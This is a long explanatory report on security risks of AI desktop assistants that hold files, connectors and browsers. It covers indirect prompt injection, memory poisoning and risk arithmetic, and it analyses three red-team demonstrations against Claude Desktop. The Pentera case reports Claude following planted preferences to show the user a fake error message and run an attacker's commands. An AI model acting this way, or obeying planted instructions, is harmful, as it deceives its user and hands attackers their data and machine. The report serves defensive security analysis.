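# Security risks when consumer AI desktop assistants hold local tools and account access

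## What desktop assistants can reach and how they can be compromised

A desktop assistant is an AI model in an app on the user's computer that can use tools as well as chat. A tool is a function the assistant can call to do something, such as read a file, run a command or send an email. Examples are Anthropic's Claude Desktop, OpenAI's ChatGPT desktop app, Microsoft's Copilot on Windows and the open-source program OpenClaw. OpenAI's Dots are similar but work from OpenAI's computers. Their competitors include Meta's Muse, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

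A desktop assistant is compromised when an attacker gains influence over it through its account, its software, the device it runs on or the material it reads. The attacker can then use the same access that lets the assistant do chores for its user. The damage depends mostly on what the user has already connected to the assistant.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types "find the invoice and email it to my accountant". The app sends the model one long text containing the request, any standing instructions and memories, and a description of each available tool. The model cannot open a folder. It can only produce more text, and when that text is a tool call (the name of a tool and the inputs for it), the software around the model runs the tool and appends the result to the long text. The model then processes the whole text again and produces the next step. For the invoice, the run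 might look like this:

1. The model calls a file search. The result is a list of three file names.
2. It calls a tool that opens the newest file. The result is the text of the invoice.
3. It searches the user's mailbox for the accountant's address. The result is an old email thread.
4. It calls the email tool with the address, a short note and the file. The result is a confirmation.
5. It makes no further call and tells the user that the invoice has gone.

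The first three steps bring in text that the user did not write, namely file names, a supplier's document and other people's emails. The model receives this text in the same stream as the request, so it can treat planted text as an instruction. The fourth step sends a message with the user's authority, and the mail provider treats it as an ordinary message from the user's account.

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, a help page for the part of Claude that carries out longer tasks, makes the same distinction. Read tools let Claude see content, and write tools let it change something, for instance by deleting a file, running a command or clicking on the screen. The distinction is useful but slightly imprecise, since even a request for a web page sends a message to whoever runs the site. Anthropic restricts Cowork's web-fetching tool to search results and addresses the user has shared,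 which limits where such messages can go.

When a program offers no tool for the assistant to call, the assistant can run the same loop using screenshots. According to OpenAI, its Computer-Using Agent, an early model built for such work, takes in current and past screenshots and its own earlier actions, then clicks, scrolls or types. It repeats these steps until the task is complete or it needs the user.

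### What an assistant may hold

The simplest kind of access a desktop assistant can have is to files. In Cowork, the user connects particular folders, and Claude can read and change their contents but must ask before permanently deleting anything. A command line gives an assistant broader access because it lets the assistant run programs. What those programs can affect depends largely on whose machine runs them. Cowork runs its commands in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers. An assistant that runs commands on the user's own computer can do whatever other programs there can do, unless something restricts it.

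An assistant that can control other apps has even broader access. Anthropic warns that when Claude operates the user's computer, there is no sandbox (a barrier that confines a program) between Claude and the screen. Claude asks before using each app, but if it clicks a link in a permitted app, the link opens even when it leads to an app the user never approved.

An assistant needs no password to read an account page or fill in a form if it works in a browser where the user is already signed in. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes one plugin that works in a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app and another that works in the user's regular Chrome, including on sites where the user is already signed in.

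Connectors, which let an assistant read or act in an online account, give it the same kind of reach without a browser. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that connecting an account is separate from setting its app permissions, which govern when ChatGPT may read from the account or act in it once access exists. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026) reported that since August 28 users can connect several Gmail, Calendar and Contacts accounts within one conversation, and that the permission OpenAI requests for Gmail and Calendar goes well beyond reading. A hostile message in a personal inbox can then end up in the text ChatGPT is working from, alongside an employer's mail.

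The last thing a desktop assistant holds is persistent state, meaning the preferences, memory, skills and configuration that carry over from one session to the next. A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with executable code, that teaches an assistant a task. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, Cowork's cloud sessions start with what Claude remembers from the user's chats, and material from a task carries back into chat. Standing instructions apply to every session. While working, Claude can also update a local folder's instructions on its own. A plugin, which in Anthropic's usage bundles skills, connectors and helper agents, attaches to the user's account, so it also appears in chat and in Claude Code, the company's programming assistant.

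ChatGPT carries information over in a similar way. OpenAI states that when Memory is on, eligible information from connected Google apps may help personalize ChatGPT. Poisoning, which means planting false or hostile content in persistent state, matters here because one bad entry can remain after the session that produced it ends and appear on another device.

### What current products reach by default

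Some desktop assistants no longer run entirely on the user's computer. Since October 6, 2026, new Cowork tasks on Anthropic's Pro and Max plans have run on the company's servers, even when the user starts them at a desk, and the Claude Desktop app connects them to the user's computer. Dots go further. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer, although the summary line of Forlini's article says that dots complete tasks "on your computer".

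| Product | Where the work runs | Reach at the start | What the user can add | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | Anthropic's servers, linked to the computer through Claude Desktop | A built-in browser and memory from chats; no local folders | Folders, connectors, plugins, the user's own Chrome, control of desktop apps, scheduled tasks | Anthropic |
| ChatGPT desktop app | A "Work locally" setting covers tasks that need the computer's apps or files | No control of apps or browsers until the user installs a plugin for it | Desktop apps, a built-in browser, signed-in Chrome, a searchable history of past activity on Macs | OpenAI |

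OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that dots start with their own computer and context from ChatGPT's memory, and that the user then connects apps. OpenAI opened dots to its Plus subscribers on December 2. Its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises chores such as catching an increase in an internet bill and starting a refund request, with the user's approval, when a television bought weeks earlier drops in price. These chores require ongoing access to the user's bills or purchases.

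Two additions arrived the same day. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager, and *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that subscribers in the United States can approve a dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) collected the sign-in details from OpenAI's help pages. With 1Password, the model never receives the password, but the dot stays signed in until the site's session expires, so one approval covers many visits. OpenAI leaves the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money, to the user.

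The unofficial setup guide *Get started with OpenClaw* describes OpenClaw as an assistant that runs on the user's own computer, uses an existing ChatGPT subscription and takes requests from a phone through Telegram, WhatsApp or a web chat. This is convenient, but it adds a security risk because a messaging account becomes another way to give orders to a program on the home computer.

Default settings also determine how often users get to approve actions. In the version of Claude that Anthropic is now rolling out, the default on consumer plans is becoming Auto. In this mode, an automated check reviews most actions and the user sees few approval requests. Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss risky actions. The check also does not cover connector tools that the user has set to "Always allow", unless the connector marks the tool as destructive. Users who want to approve actions themselves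 have to choose Manual.

What users believe an assistant can reach may differ from what it is permitted to reach. *ChatGPT's Mac App Update Made The AI Agent Provide An Entire List* (Sohail, 2026) describes one Mac user who was alarmed in July when the updated ChatGPT app seemed to list local files without authorization. This single unconfirmed complaint is weak evidence of a software fault, but somewhat better evidence that a user can lose track of what an update or an earlier click has allowed.

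### Four routes to a compromise

The first way to compromise a desktop assistant is through the user's account. Someone who can sign in as the user gets access to what the company stores under that account, including past sessions, memory, standing instructions, connectors, and scheduled tasks. This used to be mainly a loss of privacy, but the access can now extend to files on the user's computer. Anthropic lets people start a task on one device and steer it from another, and a cloud session can work in connected folders while the desktop app is open. The session can reach only the folders the user has connected, under the permissions already set, and it cannot reach the computer at all when the app is closed.

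Attackers can also get in through software installed alongside the assistant, including assistant extensions, browser extensions, skills, and servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to tools and data sources. A hostile package can steer the model through the instructions and results it supplies. It can also be a malicious program that does harm directly, in which case the model's good judgement offers no protection. Anthropic notes that local MCP servers run with the same permissions as any other program the user runs. The isolation around Cowork's own code does not confine them.

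An attacker may instead control the device, through malware or by sitting down at an unlocked computer. Malware running as the user can often read the user's files without any help from AI. The assistant adds live connections to online accounts and the ability to find the one interesting document among thousands. When a demonstration begins with a fully infected computer, only these additions should count as risks of the assistant.

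The remaining way to compromise an assistant is through the content it reads. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material such as an email, a web page or a shared document, and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. The attacker doesn't need a password or access to the machine, only a way to get text in front of the assistant. Anthropic says that for the attack to succeed, Claude must be able to read material from outside the sources the user trusts and to take actions that could hurt the user. Removing either ability makes the attack more difficult, though Anthropic doesn't say it makes the attack impossible. The invoice errand meets both conditions, as does nearly any errand that involves a mailbox.

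Moving the work to a company's servers does little against this fourth route. Anthropic says isolation limits where Claude's code runs, but not what Claude can read or do through the access the user has granted. OpenAI, as quoted by Xcelcor, says its defences for dots "help reduce the risk" of an unwanted action "but they do not eliminate it."

### Entry, steering and harmful action

Any attack that works through the assistant has to pass through three stages. Entry happens when the attacker's influence arrives, such as when a login succeeds, a package installs, or the assistant opens a message in the inbox. Steering happens when the model's next step serves the attacker's aim. Harmful action is the result, such as exfiltration (sending the user's data to someone who should not have it) or remote code execution (an attacker's ability to run programs of their choice on someone else's computer).

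In the invoice task, entry happens when the assistant opens a doctored document, and steering happens if the model then drafts an email the user never asked for. Harm happens only if that email is sent. An approval request, an automated check, or a read-only mail connector may still prevent that.

Published tests often cover one or two of these stages and take the rest as given. A test that starts with the victim's account already open can show how bad the harm would be, but not how often attackers get that far. A test that pastes hostile text straight into a model's input measures only whether the text can steer the model. Both kinds of test are legitimate, but neither measures how likely an ordinary user is to lose data.

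### What a red team measures

A red team attacks a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. The testers typically set up an assistant with invented files and accounts, decide in advance what will count as harm, and then try to cause it. Companies use both their own staff and hired outsiders. Anthropic reports using both before it made automatic approval the default in Claude Code, but its help page gives no figures for the results.

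When figures appear, the usual one is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that reach the harmful result defined in the test. If 30 of 1,000 attempts send a private file to an unauthorized person, the rate is 3 percent. The same attempts would give a higher rate if the testers counted every case in which the model began to comply, so readers can learn little from a rate unless they know what the testers counted as success.

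Attackers can also improve their odds by repeating an attack. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a success rate of 1 percent, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are rarely independent, since a model that resists one message will probably resist near copies of it, but an attacker who can easily retry still has a better chance than a single attempt would give.

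Estimating a consumer's risk from such a rate also requires knowing how often real assistants encounter hostile content. The probability of harm is the probability that hostile content reaches the assistant, times the probability that it then steers the assistant, times the probability that the steered assistant takes a harmful action. In an invented example, a test places hostile emails in front of an assistant and 20 percent of them end in harm, while one in 10,000 emails that real assistants read is hostile. An assistant that reads fifty emails a day would then encounter almost two hostile ones a year. If the true share were one in ten million, hardly any user would ever encounter one, even though the test result would be the same. Red teams can measure the 20 percent, but estimating the share of hostile email requires observing what real attackers do.

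## Why text from outside can direct an assistant's actions

A stranger's email can steer a desktop assistant because the model receives it in the same stream of text as the user's request. The model processes that text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes which token is likely to come next, given everything before it. Nothing in that computation ensures that the model follows only the user's instructions.

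### One stream for instructions and data

Apps use special markers to show where the user's message and each tool result start, and developers train models to obey the user's message and treat tool results as information. But the markers are tokens in the same stream as the text they label, and how reliably a model follows them depends on its training. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering that does "not create a hard security boundary".

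Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a careless program pastes them into the query it sends to its database. Programmers prevent this by sending the query and the typed input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why this fix does not work for prompt injection. A program can separate commands from values in SQL because SQL has a formal grammar, which English lacks. "Send the payment to the new account" is an order when the user types it and information when it appears in a supplier's letter. For this reason David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that prompt injection will ever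 have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in a model that represents instructions and data in the same mathematical space with no enforced separation between them. The proof does not rule out a model that follows only one planted instruction in a million, or software outside the model that limits what the model can do when it follows one.

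*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how much labels such as "user" and "tool output" affect the way four models represent text internally. The researchers put the same passages of web text under each label in turn and trained a simple classifier to recognize the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages did not differ, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then labelled messages from real users as tool output. The classifier still put the probability of user text at 76 to 88 percent on average, and the probability of tool output never above 20 percent. This suggests that these models mostly represent text that sounds like a user's as user text, whatever its label. The four models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

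Training a model never to follow instructions it finds in a document would make an assistant far less useful, because people ask assistants to fill in a form as its notes direct, or to do what the landlord's email asks. Skills are documents full of instructions, and MCP servers describe their tools in text that the model has to act on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, compares this with a web browser, which also routinely runs other people's code. A browser can identify which site a script came from and restrict the script accordingly, but an assistant often cannot tell where an instruction came from. Existing methods for limiting a new instruction's authority inside the model work only some of the time.

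### The confused deputy

Steering an assistant matters because of the authority it holds. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told what he called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

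Hardy could not blame any single part. The debugging code had been correct when it was written, and the operating system applied its rules. But the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and it could not specify to the operating system which authority it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

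A desktop assistant that emails an address supplied by a stranger is in the same position as the Tymshare compiler, since the mail provider sees only an ordinary message from the user's account. The attacker has more freedom than Tymshare's user did, though, because the sender of an email can propose an entirely new task, while Tymshare's user could choose only where the output went.

Another difference, according to David C, is that engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers have to limit what it can do once confused. He recommends a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would also block the legitimate invoice task, because once the assistant had opened the supplier's document, it would have only the supplier's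 authority, which doesn't include sending mail from the user's account. Information-flow control, meaning rules outside the model that stop untrusted content from deciding consequential actions, is meant to provide the protection while blocking fewer legitimate tasks.

### Indirect prompt injection

Early work on manipulating language models mostly assumed that the user was the attacker. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption in *Not what you've signed up for* and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". They noted that the injected text could come from web pages, emails, or passages that a user copies from an attacker's site and pastes into the chat.

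To test whether outside text could direct an assistant, researchers built a mock assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4. It could search, fetch pages, read and send email, look up contacts and keep notes, all using invented content. They also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat. Planted text steered both assistants, and in most cases it kept its influence for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed certain forbidden requests, but the same kind of request got through when it came from a page. In one demonstration, the mock assistant read a hostile email, looked up the user's contacts and forwarded the message to them, where it could steer the next assistant that opened it. The researchers chose these scenarios by hand and ran them on 2023 models, so the demonstrations show that such attacks are possible but don't measure how often they work.

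The main change since then is that assistants can do more. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that a successful injection in a plain chat may produce misleading text. When the assistant has tools, the same injection can make it run code, leak data or take an irreversible action.

### The lethal trifecta and the harms it leaves out

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a quick test for one of these harms, data theft. An assistant is vulnerable if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. Email can supply all three conditions, but even a request for an image can carry data to an outside server.

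Vendors have usually fixed the cases that researchers reported by blocking the route through which data could leave. They cannot do the same for combinations of tools that users put together themselves. Someone who installs one MCP server that reads private notes and another that fetches web pages may complete the trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, even though each server was safe enough alone.

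OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began rolling out to personal ChatGPT accounts in June, lets users limit outbound requests. Willison (2026) approves of it because the limits are fixed rules that do not depend on a model's judgement. OpenAI acknowledges that planted instructions can still reach ChatGPT in this mode and distort its answers.

The trifecta is a poor checklist for harms other than data theft. Willison (2025) concedes in *Prompt injection* that it covers only exfiltration.

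| Harm | Text from strangers | Private data to read | A way to send data out | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a private file | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Sending scam messages from the user's account | Yes | No | Yes | Addresses, which the attacker can supply |
| Deleting or altering files | Yes | No | No | Permission to change files |
| Planting a false memory | Yes | No | No | Permission to write to persistent state |
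| Giving the user a false summary | Yes | No | No | Nothing |

Scam messages are a clear example of a harm that needs only two of Willison's three conditions. Deletion also needs two conditions, text from a stranger and permission to change files, but the second is not on Willison's list unless permission to write in a private folder counts as access to private data. Deletion does not require a way to send data out, and Tymshare lost its billing records without anyone stealing them.

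Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the list to cover such cases. Its three properties are processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. Under the rule, an assistant should have at most two of these in one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. Willison welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the power to change things as "safe", though that pair can do damage without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers every system that matters to the user, so an assistant without it can change things only where changes do no serious harm, such as inside a sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

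On Ayzenberg's reading, deleting a family's photos requires all three properties, because the photo folder is a sensitive system. This reading preserves the rule but makes it less useful at home, where almost any folder an assistant can write to holds something its owner would miss. Blocking every way for the assistant to send data out protects the photos from theft but not from deletion.

### From one entry to many sessions

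An injection normally ends with the conversation that contains it, but it can last longer if the assistant saves text between conversations. Greshake and colleagues gave their mock assistant a store of notes, and planted text led it to save part of the attack there. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the last conversation, and then the saved text steered it again.

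A flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app followed the same pattern with a worse outcome. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that a hostile document or website could plant instructions in the app's memory that made it keep sending the user's later conversations to an attacker's server. A stranger's text could therefore change what ChatGPT used as a record of the user's own preferences.

Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026) note in *Security of OpenClaw Agents* that poisoned content can return in session after session, long after its source has disappeared. Deleting the hostile email therefore does not help a user whose assistant has already stored its instructions. How often poisoning attempts succeed is an empirical question.

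### The chance that a hostile item does harm

A hostile item has to get through entry, steering and harmful action, and then past whatever might still stop it. Write *E* for entry, *S* for steering, *A* for the assistant attempting a harmful action, and *F* for the failure of every remaining safeguard. The chance of harm is then

P(harm) = P(*E*) × P(*S* | *E*) × P(*A* | *E*, *S*) × P(*F* | *E*, *S*, *A*)

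where the vertical bar means "given". To take invented numbers, suppose that a hostile email lands in a mailbox and the assistant opens half of such emails. A fifth of those it opens steer it, half of the steered runs attempt something harmful, and the approval requests and automated checks miss a fifth of those attempts. The product is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1 percent.

Because the factors multiply, the risk of a given harm is zero if any of its factors is zero. For example, an assistant that has no way to send data out cannot steal a file, even if planted text can easily steer it. Other harms, such as deletion, may still be possible because their factors have different values.

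Each factor also has to be measured on the cases that got past the previous step, which is easy to forget when the numbers come from separate tests. For example, an automated check might miss a fifth of a broad sample of hostile actions but a larger share of those from attacks that have already steered one model. If the check is itself a language model, wording that worked on the first model may also work on the second. If the check misses half of these actions, the 1 percent becomes 2.5 percent.

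### Repeated exposure

The earlier formula for retries also applies to separate hostile items. If each of *n* items succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1 percent chance per item, that probability is again about 63 percent over a hundred items. It passes 50 percent at the 69th item and reaches about 95 percent at the 300th.

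Only hostile items count towards *n*. The mailbox in the earlier example receives about two hostile emails a year, so *n* is 2 and the yearly chance is about 2 percent. Using the year's total number of emails instead would count harmless ones as attacks and put the chance near 100 percent.

Poisoning an assistant's memory gives an attacker many chances to cause harm with a single item. Suppose one hostile email has a 1 percent chance of planting a bad memory, and each later session that uses the memory has a 10 percent chance of ending in harm. The chance of harm is 0.1 percent after one such session and about 0.96 percent after thirty (0.01 × (1 − 0.9^30)).

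The 63 percent figure for a hundred items assumes that every assistant has an independent 1 percent chance of obeying each one. The average would also be 1 percent if one assistant in a hundred had a faulty setting and obeyed every item while the others obeyed none, but a hundred items would then harm only 1 percent of users. The formula therefore probably overstates the danger from a mass mailing of near copies.

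An average success rate can understate the danger from an attacker who chooses or revises the wording. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an assistant to send out a file, and grouped them by how strongly their classifier identified the planted command as the user's. Two percent succeeded in the lowest group and 70 percent in the highest, so an attacker who finds wording that scores in the highest group can succeed more often than the average suggests. Willison summarizes a 2025 test of twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. When the testers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time.

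However, David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine an attack, and that their failed attempts can reveal them to anyone watching the logs. A company that sees the same pattern across millions of accounts can block it, which stops *n* from growing.

The same reasoning applies to a test in which no attack succeeds. In July, Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic commissioned, tested Claude Code in automatic mode on 72 scenarios of indirect prompt injection. Willison reports that none of 720 attempts worked against three current models, a large improvement on 2023. But even if the attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4 percent at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a hundred hostile items would have about a one in three chance of producing at least one success. If repeated attempts at the same scenario tend to have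 the same outcome, the test is closer to 72 independent trials, and the upper limit rises to about 4 percent. Willison would like to see independent confirmation.

The value of *n* depends on how many people plant hostile text, so analysis of the design cannot determine it. David C writes only that a wave of breaches "may follow" if developers ignore the problem. In September 2025, three years after naming the attack, Willison told *The Economist* that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this". That could mean that few attackers had tried, that the safeguards had worked, or that victims had not noticed. Counts of hostile pages and messages in circulation, and reports from people who lost something, would help distinguish between these explanations.

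## Red-team demonstrations that start from a compromised account, extension or device

Three published red-team demonstrations against Anthropic's Claude Desktop begin with an attacker who already controls the user's mailbox, one of the user's browser extensions, or a program running on the user's computer. They show how much further such an attacker could go with the assistant's help.

### From a mailbox to the computer

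*AI Double Agent*, a 2026 report by Avraham and Spektor for the security company Pentera, describes an attack that began with email. Their team was testing an outside service that gathers customers' inboxes onto one screen. The team exploited a weakness in the sign-in process and could then read thousands of live inboxes belonging to real people. Whoever controls an inbox can usually take over other accounts, because many services email a sign-in link or password reset on request. The team looked for an account that would give access to the owner's computer, and chose Claude.

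A Claude account has a Personal Preferences field, where users describe the tone they like or the way they work. The field influences every response, and Anthropic copies it to every device signed in to the account. Pentera's team signed in on the website as the user and added instructions to the field, disguised so that someone glancing at the settings would not recognize them as commands. The instructions were in Claude Desktop the next time the user opened it. This form of poisoning is very simple because the team could enter the instructions directly, whereas Greshake and colleagues had to trick their mock assistant into saving hostile text.

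The result depended on the software the user had installed. Some assistant extensions, such as Desktop Commander, let Claude run commands on the computer. If the user had one, Claude answered the next ordinary message and also ran the attacker's command. Pentera counts this as needing no extra action from the victim, who only has to open the app and type something as usual.

If the user had no such extension, the planted instructions told Claude to get the user to install one. When the user asked an ordinary question, Claude replied with a false error message that included an error code and a link, and told the user to install Desktop Commander. The extension and its installation page were genuine, so a user who checked them would have found nothing suspicious. After the user installed it and asked Claude to try again, Claude ran the command.

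Either way, the team gained remote code execution. They had Claude fetch commands from their server each time the user wrote a message, so they could change the commands without accessing the account again. The poisoned preferences would presumably keep loading until someone noticed and deleted them.

Avraham and Spektor do not say whether Claude asked for approval before it ran the command. This omission matters because, for a user who already had the extension, an approval request was probably the last thing that could have stopped the attack. They also did not test the false error on ordinary users, so their view that most people would follow it is a plausible guess.

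Pentera concludes that "The model didn't do anything wrong." Claude followed instructions in the field where it is supposed to find the user's wishes. This is a fair defence of running a command, which some users might want at the start of a conversation, but a weaker defence of the false error. Hardly anyone would ask their own assistant to deceive them, so a more suspicious model might have refused or told the user what it had found. Pentera does not name the model it used, and Anthropic has released about a dozen since, so a current one might behave differently.

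Pentera reported the attack to Anthropic in November 2025. Anthropic replied that preferences, skills and MCP connectors can run code through Claude Desktop by design. It called the result "expected functionality rather than a security vulnerability in our infrastructure" and placed it outside the scope of its programme for such reports. It also told Pentera that it was already planning improvements in line with the team's recommendations.

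### What has changed since Pentera's report

Pentera warned that Claude Cowork, released after the research, made the attack easier because an attacker no longer had to look for an extension or persuade the user to install one. That is only partly right. An attacker who poisoned the preferences might get Cowork to run a command without any extra software, but the command would not run directly on the user's own system. When Cowork launched in January 2026, it ran in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps programs apart from the real one, and new consumer tasks now run on Anthropic's servers.

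However, the move to the servers does not remove the route Pentera used. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, local connectors, and plugins that include local MCP servers, still work through the desktop app while it is open. A user who has given Claude a tool for running commands on the computer therefore probably still has the setup Pentera exploited.

Anthropic's *Release notes*, which run to November 12, list no change to how preferences sync between devices. In August Anthropic let users view, edit and delete everything Claude remembers. That would help someone with a poisoned memory, but Pentera used the preferences field, which users could already read. The same month Anthropic introduced automatic scanning of third-party skills and plugins for malicious content. Only Enterprise customers can turn it on, and it would probably not have flagged the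 genuine extension in Pentera's test. Anthropic may also have trained newer models to be more cautious about odd preferences, which might not appear in release notes.

### From a browser extension to the desktop

Dispatch, which Anthropic launched in March 2026, lets a user send tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop. Claude then carries out the tasks on the computer, using the user's local files, connectors and apps. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape*, published by Forever Security on November 4, showed that a browser extension could also send such tasks.

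The flaw was that Dispatch also accepted instructions from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai, even though, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), the website showed no link to the feature. A browser extension with permission to run scripts on claude.ai could therefore send instructions to Claude Desktop as if they came from the user. This worked only if the user was signed in to both the website and the desktop app, Dispatch was turned on, the computer was awake and the app was open.

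In the test, the script sent Claude four messages asking it to install a software package. Claude did not install it right away because the package was unfamiliar, but did so after a reassuring follow-up message, again written in the user's voice. The package opened the Calculator app, which researchers customarily use as a harmless way to show that they can start a program on someone's machine. A real attacker could have stolen files instead, within Claude's permissions.

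Claude did ask for approval. Anthropic designed Dispatch to forward permission requests to the user and to refuse them if nobody answered within ten minutes. This protects the user only if the requests arrive through a channel the attacker does not control. In this demonstration, they appeared on the web page that the extension controlled, and the script pressed the approval buttons itself.

In the test, the browser and Claude Desktop were on the same machine, so Forever Security's summary goes beyond the test when it describes code running "even on another computer". Weizman argues that the attack would also work between two computers signed in to one account, since Dispatch is meant to connect devices. That is a reasonable inference from the design, but The Hacker News points out that the researchers described this case without demonstrating it. They also reported no real attacks.

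Most of what is known about Anthropic's response comes from the researchers. They say they reported the flaw on May 14, and that Anthropic accepted it as valid five days later but closed the report as a duplicate of something it had already found internally. They say Anthropic told them on October 13 that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. The flaw was still exploitable when Weizman published in November.

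Anthropic's documents do not mention the retirement. In early November, Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* stated that Dispatch was closed to new users and that existing users "can keep using it for now". The release notes up to November 12 do not announce the retirement. Closing Dispatch to new users fits the researchers' account, but Anthropic gives no reason, and the help page did not tell existing users that an extension could use Dispatch against them. It did warn generally that a manipulated instruction could trigger actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic also advised users to know how to disconnect quickly, but did not explain how.

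Weizman argues that retiring Dispatch does not fix the underlying problem. He says browser extensions can carry out the same attack through Cowork sessions and Claude Code Remote Control, which lets people steer a Claude Code session remotely. He had not published a test of either, but promised a further report. Cowork, at least, would still limit file access to connected folders, and its cloud sessions can use local files only if they began on the desktop or are scheduled tasks.

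Weizman's test starts from a hostile browser extension, which seems to be a fairly common problem. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026), more than 900,000 people downloaded two extensions that secretly collected their chatbot conversations. One carried Google's "Featured" badge. Microsoft observes that people often give AI sidebar extensions broad permission over web pages for convenience. A harmless extension can also turn hostile through a bad update. None of these cases involved an attack on a desktop assistant.

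### False browser tabs on an infected computer

Preamble's *ToolJack* (2026) assumed a much stronger starting position, in which the attacker already had a program running under the user's account on the computer. Jeremy McHugh did the research for Preamble, an AI security company, and all the testing took place on three devices he owned.

McHugh attacked the link between Claude Desktop and Claude in Chrome, the browser extension Claude uses to read and operate web pages. The two exchanged messages through a relay on the internet. The hostile program obtained the user's Claude credentials, used them to join the relay, and took the place of the real extension. Claude's requests for information about the browser then went to the attacker, who could send back anything.

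In one test, the victim had four tabs open, but Claude reported only two, both invented by McHugh. When Claude requested the text of an invented page, McHugh supplied it and attributed it to a well-known website. Claude's summaries described pages that did not exist, while the victim's screen looked normal. Claude could not detect the false results because the relay did not require proof of where a tool result came from.

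The relay also checked which user was connecting but not which device. Credentials taken from one computer therefore worked for the Chrome extension on any other device signed in to the same account. McHugh used them to control the browser, and Claude's view of it, on a separate test machine, but he did not run programs there.

McHugh then planted instructions in the invented pages to try to make Claude run commands. He refined the text through 14 variants, from explicit orders to passages that looked like routine technical notes, and Claude refused every time. It sometimes detected that the text did not suit the site it supposedly came from, and in some cases it checked a claim with a web search before acting on it.

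Preamble credits the 14 refusals to the model's safety training, which may well be right, but it also mentions "safety classifiers", which are usually separate programs that screen a model's input or output. The test cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The refusals also don't rule out a later success. Even if the attempts had been independent, the results would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 19 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Preamble acknowledges that it tried a limited set of texts on a single product.

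Claude refused McHugh's instructions but followed Pentera's and, after some hesitation, Weizman's. This is most likely because McHugh's instructions came as the content of web pages, while Pentera wrote in the user's preferences and Weizman in the user's own messages, which the model treats as more authoritative. The tests used different wording at different times and perhaps on different models, so this comparison is weak evidence at best. Still, training a model to distrust web pages probably won't help much against someone who can write as the user.

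Anthropic has since changed Claude's default browser setup. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser*, Claude can now use a browser inside the desktop app that needs no extension and is separate from the user's own tabs and logins. Users can still choose their regular Chrome, which restores the kind of link that McHugh attacked. Anthropic does not present the new browser as a response to his findings.

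### The demonstrations compared

| Demonstration | What the attacker held | Other conditions | What the user had to do | Result shown | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentera, extension already installed | Access to the mailbox, and through it the Claude account | An assistant extension that can run commands | Send Claude any message | Remote code execution | Planted preferences load in every session until someone removes them |
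| Pentera, no extension installed | The same | None reported | Believe a false error and install an extension | Remote code execution | The same |
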